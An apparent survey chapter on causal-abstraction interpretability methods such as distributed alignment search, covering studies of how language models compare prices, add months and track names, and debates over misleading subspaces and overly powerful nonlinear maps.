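To test whether the subspace represented comparison in general, Wu and colleagues learned it on a single bracket, 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, then tested it unchanged on 2.51 to 5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the first bracket and 0.95 on the second. A price of 4 dollars is below the first bracket's lower bound but above the second's, so a subspace that only recorded whether the price exceeded 5.49 would have failed on the second.

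Adding an irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt, such as one about koalas taking naps, lowered the IIA for the two-boundary algorithm only from 0.86 to 0.83. Asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" had the same effect. This drop was concentrated in the top layers at the last token, where the model is already preparing to output a particular word. On prompts that Alpaca answered incorrectly, the IIA was still 0.71, with a similar pattern across layers and tokens. The model probably makes the same two comparisons in those cases and narrowly gets one wrong.

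These tests matter because Boundless DAS can find a subspace that seems to work even in an untrained model. In a LLaMA with random weights, it reached an IIA of up to 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 from always giving the more common answer. It even found a subspace that made the random model output "dog" and "give" in place of "yes" and "no". When Wu and colleagues changed the prompts, or moved the subspace to another random model, the IIA dropped to zero. Alpaca's success on new prompts is therefore better evidence about the model than its original score.

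Each search took about an hour and a half on one A100 graphics processor, and the whole project took roughly two weeks on 16 of them. Researchers contributed four algorithms for one kind of question. The best one nearly restates the instruction in the prompt and doesn't explain how Alpaca compares two prices digit by digit.

### Comparisons with units, and a missing carry

Later work has used the same tools on models that are better at arithmetic. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, gave several models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. With r for the number and s for the size of the unit, two of the algorithms they compared are

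(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂) > 0  
(log r₁ + log s₁) − (log r₂ + log s₂) > 0

The first procedure compares the numbers and the units separately, then adds the results. The second converts both lengths to a common scale, then compares them. In Qwen3-4B, DAS found a better match for the first procedure at every reported layer.

Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the model relies on heuristics instead of exact conversion. DAS alone cannot show this, because the two formulas are algebraically equal and both always give the correct answer. The evidence comes from the model's errors. When the two lengths were close, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preference, while 76% was explained by two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger.

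Boundless DAS can also find almost nothing. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carry digit in Olmo-3-7B as the model added four-digit numbers. Probes read the carry from the activations with modest accuracy (71 to 74% at the end of the prompt, compared with 57% for guessing the more common value). But swapping the learned subspace produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% of cases in an early version of the model and 12.5% in the final one, even though the subspace took up half of the activation. The search used only 1,024 training pairs, a twentieth as many as the Alpaca search, so it may have missed an existing representation of the carry. Dalton also acknowledges that the carry could be the wrong variable to look for.

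### How Llama works out six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month is six months after August. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Language models are known to arrange the months in a circle, but the model doesn't get its answer by moving six steps around it.

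They first used DAS to look for three variables at the last token: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. They did the same separately for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. In all four tasks, their findings changed at the MLP of layer 18, the part of that layer that processes each token on its own. The table gives the IIA for the two inputs just before this MLP and for the result just after it.

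| Task | Starting value, before | Amount added, before | Result, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, which suggests that the model had combined the inputs by then. DAS was much less able to separate the two numbers in ordinary addition, perhaps because the model had already begun to mix them.

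These scores do not distinguish a model that has computed "February" from one that has computed "14", since both lead to the same answer. To tell which it computes, Feucht and colleagues moved activations between tasks, swapping the combined subspaces of the two. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Answers of these two kinds appeared in more than 60% of cases, and the swap never made a month more likely. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered "February". Even when Llama gave the wrong month, the swap into addition produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its errors arise when it converts the sum back to a month.

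Feucht and colleagues then examined how the model represents the sum. They trained probes on ordinary addition to place each number n on circles of different periods T, at the angle 2πn/T. The probes worked well for periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the same circles appeared in the months task. A circle of period 10 separates 2 from 14, as base-10 addition requires, whereas a circle of period 12 would put them at the same point. Moving an activation to the position of another sum changed the model's answer to the corresponding month, but only after they had enlarged the circles tenfold, and it still failed on some prompts.

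DAS treats no set of axes as special, but Feucht and colleagues used the subspace it found to identify individual neurons. Only 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, wrote mainly into the subspace for the sum. Zeroing these neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others left it at 86%.

The weekday results are less convincing. The swaps matched the predictions only if Monday was numbered 5, but moving activations around the circles worked best with Saturday numbered 0. Feucht and colleagues chose both numberings after seeing the results, and admit they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

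Instead of using Boundless DAS, the researchers tried every subspace size up to 8 dimensions, or up to 16 for hours and addition. This took about 9,200 searches across all layers, variables and tasks. Each search was much smaller than the one on Alpaca, because eight directions take about 33,000 numbers to specify and a full rotation takes 16.8 million. The account covers only one model and questions that count forwards, so it excludes questions like "four months before July". It also does not explain how the model turns 14 into February.

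In a follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the months task to sums as high as 96, where Llama's accuracy was only 36.3%. They then trained the model to place the starting month and the number of months more exactly on their circles, without training it on the answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly higher than with ordinary training on the answers. But when they copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose to just 37.3%, so the training must also have changed something else that matters. This fits the earlier finding that Llama often has the right sum and fails afterwards, since placing the inputs more exactly would not fix those errors.

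### Different algorithms for different inputs

Feucht and colleagues trained DAS only on questions that Llama had answered correctly. Even on questions a model answers correctly, often no single algorithm fits. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. DAS could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, algorithms that first add two of the numbers fitted partly. An IIA of, say, 70% is hard to interpret, because the algorithm could be mostly right or thoroughly misleading.

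Pîslar and colleagues propose a combined causal model, which uses different algorithms for different inputs. The network might start by adding the first two numbers when x is small, but add all three at once when x is large. Inputs that fit none of the algorithms are assigned to a trivial model that contains only the final answer. Because the trivial model always has a perfect IIA and explains nothing, they measure the strength of a hypothesis by the share of inputs that the other algorithms cover.

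To form the groups, they test every pair of inputs in both directions. For each algorithm, they then build a group by adding inputs, starting with those that have the most successful swaps, for as long as the group's IIA stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs.

They also combined algorithms for logical formulas with 64 possible inputs. When the threshold was perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%. At a threshold of 80%, single algorithms covered every input, so combining them added no coverage.

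The higher coverage is probably somewhat inflated, because the procedure uses the same swaps to choose the groups and to score them, and it does not count swaps between inputs in different groups. It also does not explain why an input belongs to its group, so it cannot predict which algorithm the network will use on a new input. The procedure does not save labour either. The addition task took about 300 DAS searches, the logic task required 13 hand-written models, and testing every pair of the 1,000 possible sums takes about a million swaps per algorithm. Testing every pair is feasible for three small numbers but not for ordinary text.

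## The dispute over a misleading subspace in GPT-2

DAS selects a subspace because swapping it changes the output as an algorithm predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a swap can succeed even in a part of the network that plays no role in the task. The swap then works through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, so a researcher who looks only at the output will wrongly conclude that the network stores the concept there. The paper called this an interpretability illusion. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published a shorter version under the same title, adding Atticus Geiger, a developer of DAS, as an author. Geiger also co-wrote the reply that rejects the word "illusion".

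### A network with three units

The argument is easiest to follow in a network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged. Its input weights are (1, 0, 1) and its output weights are (0, 2, 1):

h = (x, 0, x)  
y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit copies x and passes it on. The first unit also copies x, but its output weight is zero, so it is causally disconnected and changing it cannot affect the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning its value is 0 for every input, but changing that value could affect the output because its output weight is 2.

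With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction (0, 0, 1) replaces the third unit's value and gives (1, 0, 5), so the output becomes 5, as it should.

We can instead swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source and the base differ by 4/√2 in this direction, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. But the third unit, which normally carries the signal, still has its old value of 1, so the whole change in output came through the second unit, which is 0 for every input.

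A swap has the intended effect only if the activation along the direction varies with the concept and also influences the output. In a sound direction, the part that varies with the concept is also the part that influences the output, whereas the misleading direction combines the disconnected unit, which only varies with the concept, and the dormant unit, which can only influence the output. Makelov and colleagues show that the effect is strongest when the direction contains equal parts of the two units. DAS searches for directions with a strong effect, and its objective does not penalize such combinations.

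### Name position in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues expected to find both ingredients in the MLPs of language models. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons per token, and a matrix W_out turns their values into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space therefore lie in the null space of W_out, meaning that the matrix multiplies them to zero. Any direction v among the neurons splits into two perpendicular parts:

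v = v_null + v_row

The null-space part is certainly disconnected, so only the row-space part, v_row, can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues proposed repeating the swap along v_row alone. If most of the effect disappears, the original swap depended on variation that the model never uses.

They tried this on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had already traced how GPT-2 small does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the last token whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that signal to find the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but those researchers had found no significant contribution from it.

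Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the name's position in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They swapped the activations' components along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. A successful swap should make the model choose the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that were not in the DAS training data.

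Few swaps in a single component flip the answer, so they mainly measured the change in the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds between the right name and the wrong one. On average it is about 3.3, which makes the right name about 27 times as likely. The fractional logit difference decrease is

1 − (logit difference after the swap) / (logit difference before)

A value of 0% means no change, 100% means the two names have become equally likely, and anything higher means the model now assigns the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

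| Part swapped | Fractional decrease | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the entire MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but swapping a single direction in it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of this effect vanished without the direction's null-space part. The problem persisted with a 100-dimensional subspace, where the fractional decrease in logit difference was 62% but fell to 17% when Makelov and colleagues separated the null-space and row-space parts.

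The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, but the test was slightly different. No direction in the residual stream is ignored by all the later layers, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as connected if it lay in the 192 dimensions that three of the name-copying heads read. They also had other evidence for the residual-stream direction. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which those heads are most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The only heads that wrote different values to it for the two name orders were those already known to send the signal.

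In a further experiment, they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, but only when computing the effect of the swap, so the model's ordinary computation was unchanged. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. They conclude that the MLP direction exists because of the layer's position rather than its learned weights. An MLP between two groups of heads receives the signal that passes between them, so some combination of its neurons will vary with that signal. Its output matrix can also write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one that the later heads read. The same should be true of many MLPs in many models.

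### Changing where the Eiffel Tower is

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the same pattern in factual recall. They took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls correctly. For each pair, they used DAS to search for a direction in an MLP that would transfer the answer, for example making the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They often found one. The effect disappeared when they used only the row-space part of the direction, and swapping the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

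This may explain a puzzle about ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding a simple matrix to the output weights of one MLP. If a and b are vectors, the edit is

W_out → W_out + abᵀ

For an activation h, ROME's edit adds (b·h)a to the MLP's output. A swap along v also adds a multiple of one fixed vector, W_out v. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely reproduce ROME's edits with a related intervention on one direction. That intervention also stopped working when they removed its null-space part.

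Other researchers had found that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that does not appear to store it. If an edit can work by opening a dormant pathway, its success is weak evidence of where the model stored the fact before the edit. The edit may still serve its purpose, which is to change the model.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object first to the row-space test. They apply it to the three-unit network and the direction (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues consider sound. The output there is 2h₂ + h₃, so the null space contains (0, −1, 2) as well as (1, 0, 0), and the sound direction splits into

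(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

Wu and colleagues find that the swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5 when it uses only the row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). The swap then has a fifth of its original effect, so the test rejects a direction that it should accept.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the row-space part at its reduced length of about 0.45, but the formula for swapping along a direction requires a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the part becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5, the swap produces (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. Rescaling therefore removes the failure, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it makes matters worse for the sound direction. They also mention that the original code does rescale.

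The test still fails with rescaling, however. The row-space part of the misleading direction also becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5 after rescaling, so it gives 5 too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the sound direction's 1.8. Either way, the test cannot identify the misleading direction in the example that introduced the problem. GPT-2's MLP is a less extreme case, because its row space has up to 768 dimensions instead of one, but a drop in the effect is still only a reason to suspect that a direction is misleading.

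Wu and colleagues argue that a good representation can have a null-space part, because inputs cause activations to vary in many directions and nothing forces that variation to avoid the null space of the next matrix. They agree that cases like the one in GPT-2's MLP will be common, but see them as a fact about the geometry of representations. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) summarises the exchange as a dispute over how common the effect is, which leaves out their agreement on that point.

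The disagreement is largely about which parts of a network count as real. If we rotate the first two axes of the three-unit network by 45°, the same network computes

y = x − x + x

Swapping along the misleading direction replaces the first x and gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, while swapping along the sound direction replaces the last x and gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. Seen this way, the network has three copies of x, two of which normally cancel, and each swap changes one copy. Makelov and colleagues make a similar point in an appendix and accept that nothing in the toy network favours one set of axes.

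They do think there is a reason to prefer one way of dividing up GPT-2. Attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work, so it makes sense to treat them as separate parts. One could still say that the MLP contains two signals about name position that cancel, but the same would have to hold for the MLP with random weights, and for many other layers that happen to lie between two communicating heads. It would be surprising if all of them took part in the task. This argument is probably the strongest part of their case, and it does not depend on the row-space test.

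Their numbers are more open to dispute. Wu and colleagues note that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions in a model that gets about 91% of the sentences right. In their own work, such as the study of Alpaca's price comparisons, a successful alignment scores around 85%. They therefore read 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. When they repeated the experiment, they got about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so anyone who judged DAS by its IIA would have picked the right location.

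They also criticise the fractional logit difference. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a decrease of about 50%, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. This warning is fair, but it doesn't describe the IOI result. With a typical starting logit difference of 3.3, a 46.7% decrease cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

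A low IIA also doesn't show that a component is irrelevant. Wu and colleagues ran DAS on each attention head of layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which the earlier analysis had identified as carrying the signal. Those two heads together still scored less than 20%. When several components share a signal, changing one of them rarely flips the answer, which is why Makelov and colleagues preferred a graded measure.

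The reply is most convincing about the factual experiment. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that transfers one known answer matches only a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and probably would not work for other facts. In the 2024 version of their work, they acknowledge that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

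### Where to search, and what to compare

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream and checking more than a subspace's effect on the output. Everything earlier layers pass on at a given token goes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass the swap there. This makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out. The toy network's three hidden units are also the only route to its output, and the misleading swap still works there.

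*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and adds a second safeguard by selecting subspaces that are nearly independent of one another, rather than those with the largest effect when swapped. A misleading direction would fail that criterion because it varies with the rest of the activation.

Another check is to swap the whole activation at the same place. This reveals the conflict in the MLP, where swapping the whole activation has an effect of −8% and swapping one direction has an effect of 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that even the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, flipping 74.8% of predictions against 54.8%. Training a direction to maximise its effect can evidently exaggerate how much the model relies on it, but the larger effect doesn't prove that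 the direction is wrong, since the comparison measures only the size of an effect.

### Activations that no input produces

The misleading swap is one example of how interventions tend to push activations outside their natural distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a simple geometric reason for this. If the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. With enough swaps, the same happens for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

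The researchers then measured the problem for three methods: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and Boundless DAS on the price task. In each case, the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

Such divergence is harmless when it does not affect later computation. For example, if the later layers depend only on the sign of some coordinate, changing its value from 2 to 7 makes no difference, even if 7 never occurs naturally with the other coordinates' values. Whether the divergence is acceptable also depends on the claim being tested, because a change that leaves the final output the same may still alter intermediate steps that the claim is about.

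It is harmful when it switches on a pathway that is normally silent. One example is a small network that answers "A" if any of three hidden units is active. One of these units computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is 0 for all four. To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then outputs "A", as intended, but the only active unit is the one that is normally inactive for both classes.

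An intervention can also have harmful effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of this network with a third class, C, the same intervention makes the network answer "C" once a signal from the context exceeds 0.75, whereas no signal below 1 could do so without the intervention. A researcher who tested only weaker signals would miss this, so the paper recommends testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far they move activations from the natural distribution.

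The proposed remedy is an extra term in the training loss, called the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, the researchers collect natural activations in which the variables already have the values that the swap should produce, and average them to get a target, h_CL. If ĥ is the activation after the swap, the extra loss is

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

and the search minimises L_DAS + εL_CL, where ε sets the weight of the new term. In the three-unit network, the target for changing 1 to 5 is (5, 0, 5). Neither disputed direction reaches it, and even the sound one produces (1, 0, 5), which no input does. The direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 reaches the target exactly and also outputs 5, so the new loss would favour it over both.

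On the price task, a small ε reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA. The researchers also used artificial data with ten classes to test a version of the loss that compares only the subspaces of the causal variables. Training on this loss alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 0.99. The resulting alignments also worked better than those from ordinary DAS on classes outside the training set.

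The researchers acknowledge that a smaller divergence is not necessarily safer, because the loss penalises harmless and harmful departures alike, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* also notes. *Whose Effect Is It?* adds that a learned swap can open a dormant pathway without an unusually large change, because the projection of a difference is never longer than the difference itself. In the three-unit network, the misleading swap moves the activation by 2.8, the sound swap by 4 and a full swap by 5.7. Nonlinear alignment maps, which researchers have also tried on IOI, do not limit the size of the change in this way.

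## Aligning an algorithm to networks that cannot carry it out

DAS rotates an activation before it swaps part of it. Causal abstraction also allows other invertible maps, which could be useful because networks seem to encode some things nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that allowing any invertible map can make the test meaningless, because a researcher can then align almost any network with any algorithm that gives the same answers. They also trained such maps and found that they could align an algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) with language models whose weights were still random.

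### When the map does part of the computing

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example of what a nonlinear map can do. Much like the equality networks, a circuit decides whether two pairs of bits both match or both differ. It stores two intermediate bits, d₁, which records whether the left pair matches, and d₂, which is already the final answer. The output copies d₂.

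We can also describe the circuit with two other bits, b₁ and b₂. Let b₁ = d₁, and let b₂ be 1 if d₁ and d₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. Then b₂ records whether the right pair matches. The map is invertible, because d₂ is 1 exactly when b₁ and b₂ are equal. Suppose the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so that d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0 and b₂ = 0. If we change b₂ to 1 and translate back, d₂ becomes 1 and the circuit outputs "true". An algorithm that computes both equalities and then compares them would do the same.

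In the new description, the circuit passes every swap test for that algorithm. At the end, though, the circuit only copies its answer, and the comparison happens in the translation from b₁ and b₂ back to d₁ and d₂. This example is fairly harmless, since the two stored bits do determine whether the right pair matches. A more powerful map can perform much more of the algorithm in place of the network.

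### The theorem

Let b and s be the activations for the base and the source, and let φ be an invertible map from activations to new coordinates. To swap a variable V, we take the coordinates for V from φ(s) and all the others from φ(b), then apply φ⁻¹ to get the new activation b_new. If φ is a rotation, this is DAS. Sutter and colleagues prove that for any algorithm A and any network N that meet five assumptions, there is a φ such that

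N(base input, with b replaced by b_new) = A(base input, with V set to its value for the source)

for every base and every source. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then 100%. The theorem also covers algorithms with several variables spread over several layers. Its assumptions are:

- Countable inputs: the possible inputs can form a numbered list, as all finite texts do, or all images of a given size.
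- Injective layers: different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
- Surjective outputs: at every layer and for every possible answer, some activation makes the network give that answer.
- Matching order of computation: the network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own place, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
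- A network that solves the task.

These are weak assumptions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights has injective layers with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. Some models may be unable to output certain rare words, which would violate the third assumption, but this seems uncommon in practice.

The two-neuron network for "and" illustrates the proof. Suppose the algorithm stores the first input as V, and the four possible input pairs are numbered 1 to 4. We choose φ to send the activation for pair i to the point (i, i), and let the first coordinate stand for V. Each coordinate then identifies the whole pair. If the base is pair 2, (0, 1), and the source is pair 4, (1, 1), the swap gives the point (4, 2). No input pair produces this point, so φ⁻¹ can assign it any unused activation. The algorithm outputs "true" after this swap, so we choose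 an unused activation for which the network also outputs "true". Doing the same for the other 11 mixed points gives a perfect score.

With infinitely many inputs, the argument needs enough distinct activations. The inputs are countable and the real numbers are not, so every coordinate can hold a separate code for every input. A network's output changes continuously with its activation, so a whole region of activations leads to each answer. The possible swaps use only countably many points, so each region always has unused points left.

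The resulting φ is a lookup table. It identifies which two inputs went into the swap, looks up the algorithm's answer, and outputs an activation that makes the network produce that answer. The network only has to be able to produce each answer when given the right activation. A rotation cannot work as a lookup table here, because in two dimensions it has a single angle, which determines all 12 mixed points at once.

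The construction needs the fifth assumption only when the intervention changes nothing, for example when base and source are the same input and the network gives its usual answer. Such pairs are rare in a large test set, so the same lookup table would give a near-perfect score even to a network that cannot do the task.

### Three kinds of map

A proof that a map exists does not tell us whether gradient descent can find one. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds. The identity map leaves the activation as it is, so each variable has to occupy a group of neurons, which they chose greedily, one neuron at a time. Orthogonal maps are those of ordinary DAS. The nonlinear maps were reversible networks, which split the activation into two halves, p and q, and compute

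p′ = p + F(q)  
q′ = q + G(p′)

F and G can be any small neural networks, and the layer is still easy to invert by computing q = q′ − G(p′) and then p = p′ − F(q). Adding more of these layers, or making F and G wider, makes the map more powerful.

Using reversible networks, Sutter and colleagues got high scores on the equality task, both in the later layers, where rotations had failed, and on networks with random weights, where the scores exceeded 80%. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because the inputs are vectors of real numbers, which are not countable, but the practical result is much the same.

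Sutter and colleagues also built a case where they knew the right answer. The input consists of three pairs of objects. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ record whether each pair matches, there are two equivalent ways to compute the output:

(e₁ and e₂) or (e₂ and e₃)  
e₂ and (e₁ or e₃)

They trained one network to store the two bracketed terms of the first formula in its second layer. With an orthogonal map, the first algorithm fitted this network almost perfectly, while the second scored about 0.75. For another network, trained to store e₂ and the bracketed term of the second formula, the second algorithm fitted best and the first scored about 0.65. When reversible networks replaced the orthogonal map, both algorithms fitted both networks almost equally well, so the fit no longer showed which algorithm a network had learned. But the comparison favours linear maps, because the training forced each network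 to store its variables in particular neurons, where a linear map can easily find them.

### Untrained language models

The most striking results come from Pythia, a family of open language models with published snapshots from throughout training. A typical IOI sentence is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second name, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

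Only the two larger models learned the task. With reversible networks, the algorithm still fitted the untrained versions of all four models perfectly. It also fitted the trained 31M and 70M models, though less well than before training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the activations of small models end up pointing in similar directions late in training, which would make the information in them harder to extract.

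They then tested snapshots of the 410M model from throughout its training. The model begins to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer reversible network scored close to 100% at every snapshot, including those from before that point. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and orthogonal maps came close to one only in the fully trained model.

The results varied somewhat between training runs. Sutter and colleagues tested five further versions of the 410M model, trained from different random seeds. One never learned the task, and another learned it but they found no good alignment for it. They attribute this failure to the training of the map. In at least one search, the loss plateaued for thousands of steps and then suddenly dropped, so a shorter search would have ended with a low score.

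### The dilemma

A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, but one who allows arbitrary maps will find every variable in every network. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma. There is no principled way to decide how powerful a map to allow between these two extremes.

Research on probes faced the same problem. A more powerful probe is more accurate, but it may have learned to compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the activation. Researchers proposed testing probes on random labels, measuring accuracy against complexity, and preferring probes with a short description, but they never agreed on a solution. Many turned to interventions because a change in the model's behaviour seemed firmer evidence. The theorem shows that interventions alone are not enough to establish what the network computes,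 since a trained map can supply computation that the network lacks, just as a trained probe can.

Philosophers faced an earlier version of this problem. An early proposal was that a physical system runs a program if some mapping matches the system's states to the program's states, step by step. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was far too easy to satisfy, and one response was to also require the right causal relations between the system's parts. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but Sutter and colleagues' result suggests that it is still too easy to satisfy unless we restrict the mapping.

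The score for linear maps on Pythia rose along with the model's ability to do the task, which counts in their favour because a test of whether a model uses an algorithm should behave this way. Sutter and colleagues tend to see this as support for the linear representation hypothesis, but say they cannot justify this formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps may have learned part of the task too. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the concept is linear.

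That restriction is probably less limiting than it sounds, because DAS can still swap the whole plane that contains a circular representation, such as that of the weekdays. It is more limiting when no small subspace contains the variable.

### Many explanations for one network

Restricting the map does not guarantee a unique answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Many algorithms can compute this function from simpler steps. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks separately whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is true.

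The researchers took only two candidate algorithms and tried assigning their variables to every group of neurons, without rotation. After removing redundant assignments, they found 159 with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm. They also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that could do the task alone and then for ways to interpret them. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

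Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several functions at once reduced this number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

The researchers count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but both can be correct, because a network can easily hold the same value in two places, for example when one layer passes it on to the next. Finding two different algorithms is a more serious problem. Preferring the simplest explanation did not leave only one, and it is not obvious that one extra neuron should count against an algorithm.

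This matters less if the aim is to predict or control a network, since several explanations may serve equally well, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make the same predictions. It matters more if someone wants to know which variables a model really computes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that an exact match under interventions does not determine where the network represents each variable, because the match still holds under any invertible recoding of the network.

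### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) describes how even a linear map can find a variable that the network does not use. Suppose a language model chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural, and we add one neuron that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" and has no outgoing connections. The new model behaves exactly like the old one, so it would be wrong to say that it chooses the verb by gender, continuing "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

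Yet a swap can make it look that way. Let the first coordinate be the new neuron and the second the direction that controls the verb. "Man" and "woman" are both singular, so their activations differ by (2, 0). Swapping along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 adds the projection of this difference, (1, 1). This moves the activation towards the plural, although both sentences are singular. The swap turns a difference in gender along one direction into a change in number along another, although the model has no connection between them.

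The misleading directions in GPT-2 also combined one part that varies between inputs and another that affects the output, but the second part was dormant on ordinary inputs. Here the model uses the second part all the time, so a search for unusual pathways might not reveal the problem. Real models contain no such artificial neuron, but they have directions that distinguish inputs by properties irrelevant to the task. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, DAS found false variables of this kind in two experiments, one on grammatical agreement and one on two-digit addition.

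### Testing whether a map generalises

The main reply to the vacuity theorem is that the theorem proves only that a map exists. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, with a separate entry for every pair of inputs. Nothing guarantees that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues make this point themselves.

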